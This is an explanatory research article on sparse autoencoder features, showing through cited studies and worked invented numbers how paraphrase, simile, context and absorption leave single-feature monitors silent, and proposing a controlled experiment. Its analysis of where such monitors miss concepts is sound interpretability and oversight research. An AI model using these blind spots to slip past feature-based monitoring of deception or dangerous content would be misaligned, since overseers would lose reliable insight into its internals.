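# Why concepts spread across many sparse autoencoder features when they are expressed indirectly, and what that means for feature-based monitoring

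## Sparse autoencoder features and the ways a text can express a concept

A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token, called the token's activation. In the model used in *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automatic descriptions of a model's internals go wrong, each activation has 3,584 entries. Any information the model has computed about a token at that layer must be somewhere in those entries.

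Single entries in a model's activation vector are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents a concept as a direction in activation space (a particular combination of many entries) rather than as a single entry.

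A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites each activation as a short list of active features, picked from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Many features seem to stand for one concept each, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script or errors in code. Bricken and colleagues named monitoring as a use for them, where a system watches one feature and raises a flag when it becomes active. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) later found features related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. But such a monitor depends on the feature being active whenever the concept is present, and people often convey a concept without naming it.

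### How an SAE decides which features are on

The SAE takes one activation x and works in two steps. The encoder computes a number for every feature in the dictionary:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

The matrix W_enc has one row per feature. To get a feature's raw score, the encoder multiplies that row with x entry by entry, sums the products and adds the feature's offset from b_enc. The function σ turns the raw scores into feature activations a_1, a_2 and so on, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector from the few that remain:

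x̂ = b_dec + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + a_3 d_3 + …

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, a vector with as many entries as x, and b_dec is a constant. Training adjusts both steps to make the following loss small over a very large number of activations (8 billion for Bricken and colleagues):

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(a)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the reconstructed vector is from the original. S(a) is a penalty for using many features, and λ sets its weight. Raising λ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues held about 1, 4 and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, and their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. The features therefore missed up to 35% of the variance, which may include some of what the model represents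 about a text.

The choice of σ matters for weakly expressed concepts. Suppose four features have raw scores of 3.0, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5 on some token (invented numbers):

- **ReLU**, the original rule, sets negative scores to zero and keeps 3.0, 0.8 and 0.3. It leaves many small positive values standing, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, point out, so it needs a penalty. The common one, called L1, is the sum of the feature activations. Its side effect is to shrink every activation, including the ones that ought to be large.
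- **JumpReLU** gives each feature its own threshold, which the SAE learns in training. Scores below the threshold become zero and scores above it pass through unchanged. With a threshold of 1 for all four features, only 3.0 survives. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, who introduced this kind of SAE, pair it with a penalty on the plain number of active features, called L0.
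- **TopK** keeps the K largest scores and sets the rest to zero. With K = 2 it keeps 3.0 and 0.8. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used it for a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. It needs no sparsity penalty, since K fixes the length of the list in advance.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a variant in which the number of active features varies by input, so a token with little information can have fewer active features.

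Under any of these rules, an activation of zero means that the feature's score fell below the cutoff, which does not establish that the concept is absent. A JumpReLU feature whose score falls just short of its threshold outputs zero, as does a feature unrelated to the text. A TopK feature can drop to zero because K other features score higher on that token, even if its own score has not changed.

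### Where a feature's label comes from

Training doesn't label features, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each one responds to. For dictionaries of this size, they use another language model to do this. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) use a recent version of this procedure in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*. For each feature, they sort documents into bins by how strongly the feature fires, with an extra bin for documents where it doesn't fire. They sample ten documents across the bins, crop each to a snippet around the token where the feature fires most strongly, and highlight every token where it exceeds 10% of its maximum. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then writes a description of at most 20 words. To test the description, they give the same model only that description and 50 documents, and have it guess each document's bin. The description's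 score is the rank correlation between the guessed and actual bins.

Older work relied on the texts that activate a feature most strongly. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, display examples drawn from the top 20. Newer protocols also sample weaker activations. *DECODE* uses five examples from each of four bands of activation strength, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile.

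This helps describe what a feature does when it is on, but does little to reveal the texts on which it should have come on and did not. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gives the example of a feature for harmful requests. Even if all its activating examples are harmful requests, it may fire on all harmful requests or only on an arbitrary subset. Bricken and colleagues call a feature specific if the concept is usually present when the feature is on, and sensitive if the feature is usually on when the concept is present.

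The scoring step can fail to reveal that a feature misses many texts about its labelled concept, because most of the inactive texts it uses are random. Suppose one snippet in 10,000 is about boiling water. If each test includes 50 random inactive snippets, about 199 tests out of 200 will contain none about boiling water. A feature that misses half of all texts about boiling water could therefore have a perfect score under the label "boiling water". *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a harder test, using texts on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction fires. These texts should be more likely to include the ones the feature misses.

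Templeton and colleagues had the same trouble measuring sensitivity, because they had no good way to generate an unbiased supply of texts about each concept. They could check specificity by having Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 activating texts per feature from 0 to 3. They also suspected that many features represent something narrower than their examples suggest.

Some features have labels that clearly don't describe what activates them accurately. Gao and colleagues describe a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scores highly. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one feature was publicly labeled as web development instructions, but texts written to fit that label did not activate it. It responded to the programming language Dart and a few of its core objects. Another feature had a label about third-person singular verbs but fired on the word "Hates"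 in film titles. It is less certain how common such mismatches are. Dugan and colleagues informally checked a subset of their features and found that about half had near-perfect descriptions, while the other descriptions were too broad to varying degrees.

### Five ways to say that water is very hot

A label that is too broad does no harm as long as every text about the concept uses the wording on which the feature fires. The problem begins when the wording changes. Take the concept of very hot water:

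| Form of expression | Example | What the reader has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "The water is boiling." | The meaning of the word |
| Paraphrase | "The water is bubbling hard and giving off steam." | That these signs amount to boiling |
| Simile | "The water is like lava." | Which property of lava carries over |
| Context | "The cook stands over the pot, waiting for the lid to rattle." | The scene: water in the pot, steam pushing up the lid |
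| World knowledge | "The pot holds water at 100 °C." | The boiling point of water at sea level |

Every form except the direct one is an indirect expression, which conveys the concept without using its usual word. The cook's sentence, for example, mentions neither water nor heat.

The boundaries are not sharp, and a reader who has never seen a pot boil will not understand what the lid implies. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) has a much finer scheme, which sorts the ways social media users hide sensitive meanings from moderation into 11 classes and 33 sub-classes. Its "semantic circumlocution" class, which works by description or by inference from context and shared knowledge, covers the paraphrase, the cook and the 100 °C. Another class covers metaphor and metonymy, and would be the closest match for the simile. Most of the remaining classes disguise the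 form of a word, as in "coc@!ne", which raises a different problem. These classes may also overlap, but two annotators agreed well on whether a post contained any indirect expression (Cohen's κ of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement). They found one in 44.8% of 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, a higher share than in ordinary traffic because the researchers deliberately collected extra posts with suspicious terms.

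Suppose a dictionary has a feature labeled "boiling water" that fires strongly on the direct sentence. It may fire just as strongly on an indirect sentence. If it doesn't, one of three things happens.

In *dispersal*, several features each weakly represent the concept in a single text. The paraphrase might weakly activate features for bubbles, steam, kitchens and heat, as well as the "boiling water" feature.

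In *substitution*, different features represent the concept in different texts. The sentence with 100 °C might strongly activate a feature for temperatures in Celsius instead of the "boiling water" feature that the direct sentence activates.

*Silence*: the expected feature is off, and no other feature visibly carries the concept. The cook and the lid are the likeliest candidates here.

These three names, like the five forms in the table, are working terms coined here, not established vocabulary, but the phenomena are real. Bricken and colleagues documented a small substitution in their otherwise very good feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. In a random sample, though, the feature stayed off on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fired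 on exactly those five. They found that when a main feature has such gaps, another feature often fires in its place. Training can also cause gaps by dividing a broad feature into narrower ones (feature splitting) or by keeping a general feature off wherever a more specific one is active (feature absorption).

### A plain word with four features

It would be wrong to picture direct expression as one word and one feature. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, a philosophical paper on whether word meanings break down into parts, looks at the word "growing" in the third sentence of *Moby Dick*, where the narrator finds himself "growing grim". Four features of Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model contribute to a degree visible at two decimal places:

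| Feature | Human label | Activation, as % of the feature's own maximum |
|---|---|---|
| #347 | "grow" / "grown" | 45.44 |
| #3962 | Words predicting me/myself/I (with a question mark) | 15.02 |
| #3139 | Word endings with "-ing" | 12.43 |
| #3663 | Physical or human-body-related verbs | 8.29 |

Grindrod chose this token because it had so few active features. Tokens usually have more, and some of them are hard to connect with the meaning of the word. Even here, the labels are unreliable. The automatic label of #3663 describes physical actions and states that involve force or effort, which hardly fits growing grim. Grindrod looked at the feature's strongest examples, and they suggest verbs that go with a body part, as in "her nostrils flared".

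In Grindrod's reading of the example, the "grow" feature accounts for most of the core meaning, while the other three represent the grammatical form, the first person and the body part. The four active features describe different things about the token, so counting them overstates how far any one concept has spread. The percentages do not help much either, because each is relative to a different maximum. Measuring the spread requires a common scale that scores each feature only by how much it contributes to the concept of interest.

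### Measuring the spread

Such a scale starts from a concept direction v, a vector of length 1 in the model's activation space along which texts with the concept differ from texts without it. A simple way to get one is to average the activations of labelled texts with the concept, subtract the average for texts without it, and rescale the result. The contribution of feature i to the concept is then

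s_i = a_i (d_i · v)

where a_i is the feature's activation and d_i · v measures how far its direction lines up with v. The product is zero for a feature at right angles to v, however strongly it fires. If v stands for growth, the "-ing" feature should get next to nothing. The definition follows from the decoder: multiply both sides of its equation by v, and the position of the rebuilt activation along v comes out as a constant plus the sum of all s_i.

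How many features share that sum? For contributions that are zero or positive, the effective number of features is

N = (Σ s_i)² / Σ s_i²

Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament when some are large and some tiny. N equals n when n features contribute equally, and 1 when one feature contributes everything. Doubling all the contributions doesn't change N.

Invented contributions of five features, A to E, show how the measure behaves. The monitor in the last column watches feature A with a threshold of 4:

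| Case | A, B, C, D, E | Sum | N | Flag? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct expression | 8, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Dispersal | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Substitution | 1, 8, 1, 0, 0 | 10 | 1.5 | No |
| Silence | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.4 | 2.7 | No |

For direct expression the calculation is 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5. For dispersal it is 100/20 = 5. Both texts have the same total amount of the concept, and a threshold of 4 on the largest feature catches only the direct one. (A real monitor reads a_i, not s_i, but for a single feature the two differ only by the fixed factor d_i · v, so a threshold on one converts into a threshold on the other.)

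N is the same for substitution as for direct expression, so telling them apart requires looking at which features are large. For silence, N is 2.7, but this means very little because the total contribution is so small, and the sum is the number to use instead. The formula also fails when some contributions are negative. For example, contributions of 5 and −4 would give an effective number of 0.02. Features that point away from the concept therefore need to be tallied separately.

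No published experiment seems to have tested one concept in all five forms of expression and reported these quantities. Evidence on dispersal, substitution and silence therefore has to come from studies that measured similar quantities.

### Scoring a monitor

Most of those studies report a detector's performance using three measures. Recall is the share of texts containing the concept that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that contain the concept. The false-positive rate is the share of texts without the concept that the detector flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 texts contain the concept and the detector flags 40 texts, 30 of them correctly. Recall is 30/50, or 60%, precision is 30/40, or 75%, and the false-positive rate is 10/950, or about 1%.

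Precision depends heavily on how rare the concept is. If the same monitor runs on a service where one text in 10,000 contains the concept, a million texts yield 60 correct flags and about 10,500 false ones. Precision drops to 0.6%, although recall and the false-positive rate have not changed.

Indirect expression mainly lowers a detector's recall, and making the detector more permissive to raise recall usually produces more false flags. In an example from outside SAEs, Firoozfar and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to mark coded expressions in posts, and it found 48% of them with a precision of 79%. With their taxonomy in the prompt, it found 62%, but precision fell to 71%. Lowering a single feature's threshold, say from 4 to 1.5, would similarly catch the dispersed text in the table above, but weak activations are less reliable. Of the tokens on which Bricken and colleagues' Arabic feature was barely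 active, 25% were Arabic script, compared with 98% of those where its activation was above 5.

Work on feature labels also uses precision and recall, but there they measure how well a label predicts when a feature fires, so the values are reversed. Gao and colleagues describe an overly broad label as having good recall and poor precision. The label "stop" covers every case in which the unit fires, but also many in which it does not. As a detector for the word "stop", the same unit has good precision, because the word is there whenever it fires, and poor recall, because it misses every "stop" outside its two phrases. A monitor that relies on a narrow feature with a broad label is therefore likely to miss cases that the label covers.

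The main alternatives to a single-feature monitor are linear probes and sparse probes. A linear probe ignores the SAE and computes a weighted sum of all the entries of x, with weights learned from labelled examples. If its weights lie along v, it gives the same total of 10 for direct expression, dispersal and substitution, and it also picks up any part of the concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that uses only k SAE features as inputs. With k = 5 it could add up features A to E. With k = 1 it is effectively a single-feature monitor whose feature is chosen using labelled data rather than by its label. Gao and colleagues tested their dictionaries with k = 1 probes, fitting one to every feature on each of 61 classification tasks and keeping the best. They used the raw scores from before the TopK cut, so their probes could draw on weak values that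 TopK would set to zero in the activations a monitor reads.

Features fire on individual tokens, but a monitor has to judge whole texts, so it must combine activations across tokens. Dugan and colleagues take each feature's highest activation in the document and train a classifier on these maxima with an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to zero without fixing k beforehand. A feature that fires only once in a long document still counts in full under this method, but the classifier misses any feature that stays just below its activation threshold on every token.

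Both kinds of probe need labelled examples, and which examples are chosen matters as much as which probe is used. If every positive example contains the word "boiling", training can put all the weight on whatever represents that word, and the probe may do no better than the single feature did on the example of the cook and the lid.

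## Features that stay silent when the same meaning is reworded

A feature can miss a text about its concept even when the text uses the concept's ordinary word. A monitor would therefore miss some direct mentions of a concept, and paraphrase or simile could add to those misses. Tian and colleagues measured this problem using *feature sensitivity*, the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to those known to activate it.

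### How often features miss similar texts

Their method has four steps:

1. They run 2 million tokens of ordinary text through the model and the SAE. For each feature they keep 15 snippets on which it fires, ten of them the strongest and five sampled with a preference for strong activations. A snippet is the activating token with ten tokens on either side.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, receives the snippets with the activating tokens marked. It writes ten new texts that keep whatever the snippets have in common and vary where the snippets vary.
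3. They run the new texts through the model and check whether the feature fires on each one.
4. The share on which it fires is the feature's sensitivity. Seven out of ten gives 0.7.

The prompt in step 2 contains no label for the feature. If GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts to fit a label, a text's failure to activate the feature could mean either that the feature was unreliable or that the label was wrong. In trial runs, adding automatic labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

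Tian and colleagues first tried this on a dictionary of 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They sampled 10,000 features and kept 2,061, dropping those that fired too rarely to supply 15 snippets or stopped firing on too many of their own snippets once these were shortened. Most of the remaining features had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between label score and sensitivity was only 0.24, so a feature with an excellent label can still fail to fire on many texts that fit the label.

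A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had written bad texts. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with a feature's activating examples, without knowing where each text came from. Of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature, the annotators rated 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples and one "unrelated". They also rated 83% of the 24 texts that had activated the feature "indistinguishable", but there were too few texts for the difference to be meaningful.

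Some of the misses happened because little text came before the word that should have activated the feature. In around 30% of the generated texts, at most five tokens preceded that word, and features failed more often when the preceding text was short. This may explain three of the eight features that had excellent labels but a sensitivity of zero.

Sensitivity also fell as dictionaries became wider. Across 29 SAEs for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with 1 million, so the average share of misses roughly doubled, from about 7% to about 14%. Adjusting for how often features fire did not remove the decline. Tian and colleagues also tested seven SAE variants on two models, with dictionaries of up to 65,000 features. They found the same decline in all seven, including the Matryoshka SAE, which was designed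 to avoid problems that come with width.

The decline suggests that features in wide dictionaries have gaps that their examples don't reveal. Feature absorption is one known cause of such gaps. Narrower features alone shouldn't produce the decline, because the new texts imitate each feature's own examples and so should become narrower too. If a feature for San Francisco shrinks to one for the city's hills, the snippets given to GPT-4.1-mini would be about hills, and so would the texts it writes.

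These figures are probably too optimistic for a monitor that has to catch indirect expression. The method excludes rare features and those that need a long context. The new texts also keep whatever the examples share, which usually includes the wording. In the paper's illustration, the examples for one feature are about watermelons, and every new text contains the word "watermelon" instead of only describing the fruit.

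### A score just below the threshold

One possible cause of silence is the cutoff that decides which features are on. Suppose a JumpReLU feature for boiling water has a threshold of 3, and its raw score is 9 on the direct wording and 2.6 on a paraphrase (invented numbers, like those for the unrelated text):

| Text | Raw score | Feature output | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wording | 9 | 9 | 9 |
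| Paraphrase | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Unrelated text | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The probe uses the same direction as the feature's encoder but has no cutoff, so it can separate the paraphrase from the unrelated text, while the feature gives 0 for both. Whether that helps depends on how unrelated texts score in general. If nearly all of them stay below 1, a monitor could use the probe with a cutoff of 2 and catch the paraphrase with few false flags. If many of them reach 2.6, the probe's reading is weak evidence of the concept, and the feature's cutoff was filtering out noise.

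In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in TopK SAEs, where only the k highest-scoring features can be active. For each feature active on a text, they recorded how far its score was above the cutoff and whether it stayed active on a paraphrase. In GPT-2, a small, old language model, the features closest to the cutoff became inactive 94.1% of the time, and those farthest from it 0.6% of the time.

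One feature ranked last among the 128 active features on the original text, just 0.022 above the cutoff. On the paraphrase it fell to rank 155 and became inactive. In the 49 dropouts that Huang and colleagues examined closely, the median rank on the paraphrase was 158, in a dictionary of 12,288 features. A typical feature in this group scored higher than almost 99% of the dictionary even though its output was zero. Distance from the cutoff only partly explains which features drop out. When a feature that dropped out was compared with one that stayed active, the dropout was closer to the cutoff about 73% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

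Rare features went silent most often. Features active on at least half of the activations had a sensitivity of 0.956 in the widest dictionary, while those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations had a sensitivity of 0.585. On a larger set of 1,712 pairs, rare features had a sensitivity of 0.467, so they went silent on more than half of the paraphrases. Huang and colleagues left features active on less than 0.5% of activations out of these averages, but a monitor would often need a feature that rare, such as one for Arabic script.

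Two things limit how far these rates apply elsewhere. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations of all tokens in a text before applying the SAE, but the SAE was trained mainly on single tokens, and a monitor would normally apply it to single tokens too. The rates also vary widely between models. Rare features had a sensitivity of at least 0.929 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 0.672 in Gemma-2-9B.

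They also disagree with Tian and colleagues about the cause. In GPT-2, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 0.645 to 0.497, averaged over three widths, while quadrupling the width made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries, and higher sensitivity when more features were active at the same width. The type of SAE can't fully explain the disagreement, since Tian and colleagues' seven variants included TopK, but the range of widths might. The GPT-2 dictionaries had 3,072 to 12,288 features, far fewer than 1 million. When Huang and colleagues widened a Gemma-2-9B dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features and kept k at 64, sensitivity fell from 0.672 to 0.647, even though the cutoff was no more crowded. Width may therefore have its own effect in larger dictionaries, but three SAEs at each width are limited evidence.

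Training can partly reduce the problem. Forcing a wider gap between the last active feature and the first inactive one quadrupled reconstruction error and made rare features even less sensitive. A more targeted method worked better. It penalises the SAE when a feature that is active on the original text loses its lead over close competitors on the paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555 on the larger GPT-2 set, but added only 1.7 percentage points in Qwen and nothing in Gemma. Some of the improvement may come from features staying on more readily whatever the text. The share of active features that stayed active on a true paraphrase rose by 6.5 points, but judging from the reported figures, it also rose by about 5.5 points on a paraphrase of a different text.

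### Rewording whole sentences

JumpReLU features also stop firing under paraphrase. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 reword 300 sentences from news, travel and children's texts, keeping their length similar. Native speakers accepted 96% of the English paraphrases as natural and faithful, and corrected the rest. Karne then compared the features active on the last token of each version, using SAEs for Gemma-3-27B with 16,384 features, of which 10 to 20 are active on a typical token.

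The Jaccard index measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. It averaged 0.63 for English sentences and their English paraphrases. If each version has 15 active features, they share 11 or 12, and each has three or four that the other lacks. Changing the language as well as the wording lowered the overlap to 0.39, still well above the 0.13 for an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one.

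Most of the features on a token therefore still fire after an ordinary paraphrase, but a single-feature monitor works only if its one feature is among them. Karne looked at features whose labels describe content and which fired on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These features failed to fire on the English paraphrase 14.8% of the time at layer 16 and 7.3% at layer 53, near the end of the model.

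These rates probably make the features look more reliable than they are. The Russian paraphrases were translations of the English ones, so each feature had already fired on the new wording in Russian before Karne tested it on the same wording in English. Features chosen only because they fired on the original sentence would probably miss more paraphrases. Karne did not check whether a related feature fired when the expected one did not, so some misses may be cases where a related feature fired instead.

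### Is the feature unreliable, or is its label wrong?

Arguably, many of these misses reflect inaccurate labels rather than failures of the features. Suppose a feature labelled "boiling water" stays off when a text describes water as "bubbling hard and giving off steam". The feature may track the word "boiling", or recipe instructions, rather than boiling water itself.

Huang and colleagues accept that some of their rare features may represent wording or grammar, in which case those features should stop activating when the text is paraphrased. Labels can also be too narrow. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined five coffee-related features from one SAE, each with a different label. It tested every feature on ten terms chosen to fit each of the five labels. Every feature responded to every group of terms, and none responded clearly more strongly to the terms that its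 own label described.

The objection is weaker against Tian and colleagues, who used no labels and whose annotators mostly couldn't tell the missed texts from the activating ones. A feature could still track some regularity the annotators didn't notice, but Karne's results on Serbian are harder to explain this way. Serbian is written in both Latin and Cyrillic script, and a program can convert text from one to the other without changing a word. At layer 53, the content features missed 25.6% of the sentences in Latin script and 34.6% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian.

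It seems more reasonable to say that the feature detects its concept unreliably, since the content of the sentence hasn't changed. Changing the label to "Olympic athletes, except sometimes in Serbian Cyrillic" would save the objection, but the label would then only list where the feature fires. Karne also manually checked a sample of the missed features and found that most labels were accurate for the texts that activated the features most strongly.

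Raw scores could help settle individual cases. In the invented example above, the paraphrase scores 2.6 and unrelated text scores 0.2, which suggests that the feature's direction responds to the meaning but the cutoff hides this. If the paraphrase also scored 0.2, the feature would more likely be tracking something found only in the direct wording, and its label would be too broad. The ranks that Huang and colleagues report for their 49 dropouts fit the first case, but confirming it would require the ranks of the same features on unrelated texts.

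A monitor misses the text in both cases because the person who built it relied on the label. If the text scores 2.6, below the cutoff, a lower cutoff or a probe along the same direction can catch it. If the feature only tracks the word "boiling", the monitor needs a different feature or a direction learned from more varied examples.

### The same word in a different context

Features can also switch off when the word stays the same but its context changes. Putting "yellow" before "shovel", for example, can turn off some of the features for "shovel" rather than only adding some for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 series of sentences that placed up to five adjectives before a noun in "This is a …", comparing the features active on the noun itself. Adding adjectives typically turned off between 20% and 60% of the features active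 on the bare noun, and more adjectives led to greater losses. The trends were similar across models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

In the model's middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. Bolik and colleagues found that about 80% of these features had raw scores near zero on the noun, and only a few were strongly negative. For JumpReLU SAEs, "near zero" meant less than one threshold away from zero in either direction. With a threshold of 3, both 2.6 and 0 would qualify, so the result doesn't show whether a feature narrowly missed the threshold or lost its signal completely. Bolik and colleagues thought feature absorption explained only part of the effect, because Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern.

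This is good evidence that the features on a word depend on its context, so someone building a monitor can't assume that a feature active on a bare noun will stay active in a longer phrase. It is much weaker evidence that the model or the SAE has lost the concept of a shovel. Adding "yellow" changes both the meaning of the phrase and the grammar around the noun, which no longer comes straight after "a". Some features may have switched off because what they represent was no longer present. The count also gives a barely active feature the same weight as the strongest one, so losing 40% of the features could mean losing only a little activation. Bolik and colleagues say that the result may not carry over to paraphrases.

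Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, found a more orderly pattern in whole sentences. Adding "loyal" to "There is a dog" activated more of the features associated with adjectives, and they describe the effect of added words as largely additive. The two results are compatible because Bondielli and colleagues looked for features that a new word adds, whereas Bolik and colleagues looked for features that the old word loses.

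Their study also found that a category such as "noun" or "verb" had a group of features rather than a single one. On new text, at least one feature in the right group was active for over 95% of the words in most categories. But in short test sentences, flagging a category whenever any feature in its group fired gave an average recall of 94% with a precision of only 19%. A monitor that works this way catches many cases that a single feature would miss, but it can raise far too many false alarms.

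Bolik and colleagues also tested whether sets of active features match human ideas of similarity. They used data from classic psychology experiments in which people rated, for example, how typical a robin or a penguin is of the category "bird". When they clustered words by the number of SAE features the words shared, the clusters matched human categories no better than clusters made from dense vectors (the model's own activations or word embeddings), and the best SAE result was often worse. The match with human typicality ratings was close to zero in most categories. Dense vectors also did poorly on typicality, so the SAE didn't introduce this problem, though it didn't correct it. Someone choosing test sentences for a monitor therefore can't rely on intuition to judge which are close to the concept, since a sentence that seems typical to a reader may share no more features with the concept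 than an unusual one does.

### The missing comparison

No one seems to have published even a two-way comparison that counts the active features for an explicit and an implicit statement of one concept, such as a simile. A few studies come close:

- *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares literal and metaphorical uses of words such as "cold", "sharp" and "bright". It doesn't use an SAE, but converts the difference between two activations into the words the model would predict. The literal uses led to words from the physical domain, and the metaphorical ones to a different domain for each word, such as emotion for "cold". There was no general marker of figurative language.
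- *Exploring Task Performance with Interpretable Models via Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2025) lists SAE features that are active on metaphorical words such as "flowed", and some of them match the intended meaning. It includes no matched literal sentences with which to compare the number of features.
- *exploring decomposability of sae features*, a forum post, asks whether features break down into simpler parts, in the way that "Einstein" might break down into "German", "physics", "relativity" and "famous". Many did and many did not, so one can't assume that a description made up of such parts will activate the feature for the whole.
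- Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, use 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". In half of the pairs the word has the same meaning both times, and in the other half it doesn't. They check whether the most active feature on the word stays the same.

The pairs of Minegishi and colleagues are a useful model, but the missing test would reverse them by keeping the meaning fixed and changing the words. It would need many concepts, each expressed in all five forms from the first section. Every sentence would also need a control with similar wording but without the concept:

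| Form | With the concept | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "The water is boiling." | "The water is dripping." |
| Paraphrase | "The water is bubbling hard and giving off steam." | "The water is trickling down and leaving a stain." |
| Simile | "The water is like lava." | "The water is like glass." |
| Context | "The cook stands over the pot, waiting for the lid to rattle." | "The cook stands over the pot, waiting for the phone to ring." |
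| World knowledge | "The pot holds water at 100 °C." | "The pot holds water at 10 °C." |

The controls are needed because indirect wording activates features unrelated to the concept. Any comparison might activate features for similes, and any temperature might activate features for numbers and units. Subtracting the control's activations from its partner's would remove much of this. Using matched pairs would also hold the topic constant, since both sentences are about water or a kitchen.

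The sentences above range from four to twelve words, and some feature is more likely to fire on a longer text. The researchers would therefore have to pad the short sentences with neutral words until all five forms were about the same length. Karne kept unrelated comparison sentences within three words of the originals, which seems a reasonable standard.

Token position can also affect which features fire. Bondielli and colleagues found features that fired on whichever word came first in a sentence. When another word was put in front, the features fired on that word instead. The simplest solution is to end every text with the same neutral words, such as "This was in the kitchen", and read the features on the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole text. The researchers should also record each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, because a real monitor would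 scan every token, and the concept might not be represented at the end.

Before looking at any features, they would ask human readers and the model whether each text conveys very hot water. If the model answers incorrectly, the text can't show anything about the SAE. They would then compute the concept direction from other texts in all five forms, so that it doesn't favour the direct wording. They would measure the features' total contribution along this direction, the effective number of features N, and which feature contributes most. They would also include two direct sentences for each concept to see how much these measurements vary when the concept and form stay the same.

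We could use these numbers together to distinguish dispersal from substitution. If the total is low, indicating silence, a linear probe on the whole activation would help to identify the cause. If the probe still detects the concept, the activation contains the information but the SAE's active features don't carry it. If the probe also fails, the model may not have inferred at that layer and token that the water is hot, even if it can say so when asked.

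## How training for sparsity moves a concept into narrower features: the word "short"

Some features stay inactive because this lowers the training loss. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a feature in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words beginning with S but not on "short". Another feature, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires there instead and also supplies the first-letter information. The paper calls this *feature absorption*. It can happen whenever a narrow concept always comes with a broader one, as "short" always comes with an initial S.

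### Why switching a feature off lowers the loss

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" as a direction u and the word "short" as a direction w, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Leaving aside everything else about the token, the activation is u + w on "short" and u on any other word with S. An SAE with two features can rebuild both vectors exactly in two ways:

| Solution | Feature | Encoder: fires on | Decoder: adds |
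|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | "starts with S" | Every word with S | u |
| Ideal | "short" | "short" | w |
| Absorbed | "starts with S" | Every word with S except "short" | u |
| Absorbed | "short" | "short" | w + u |

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of tokens start with S and 1% are the word "short". In the ideal solution, the two features are active on 10% and 1% of tokens, for an average of 0.11 active features per token. In the absorbed solution, they are active on 9% and 1%, for an average of 0.10. The reconstruction is equally good, so any penalty on the number of active features favours absorption. The recall of the "starts with S" feature falls from 100% to 90%, while its precision stays at 100%.

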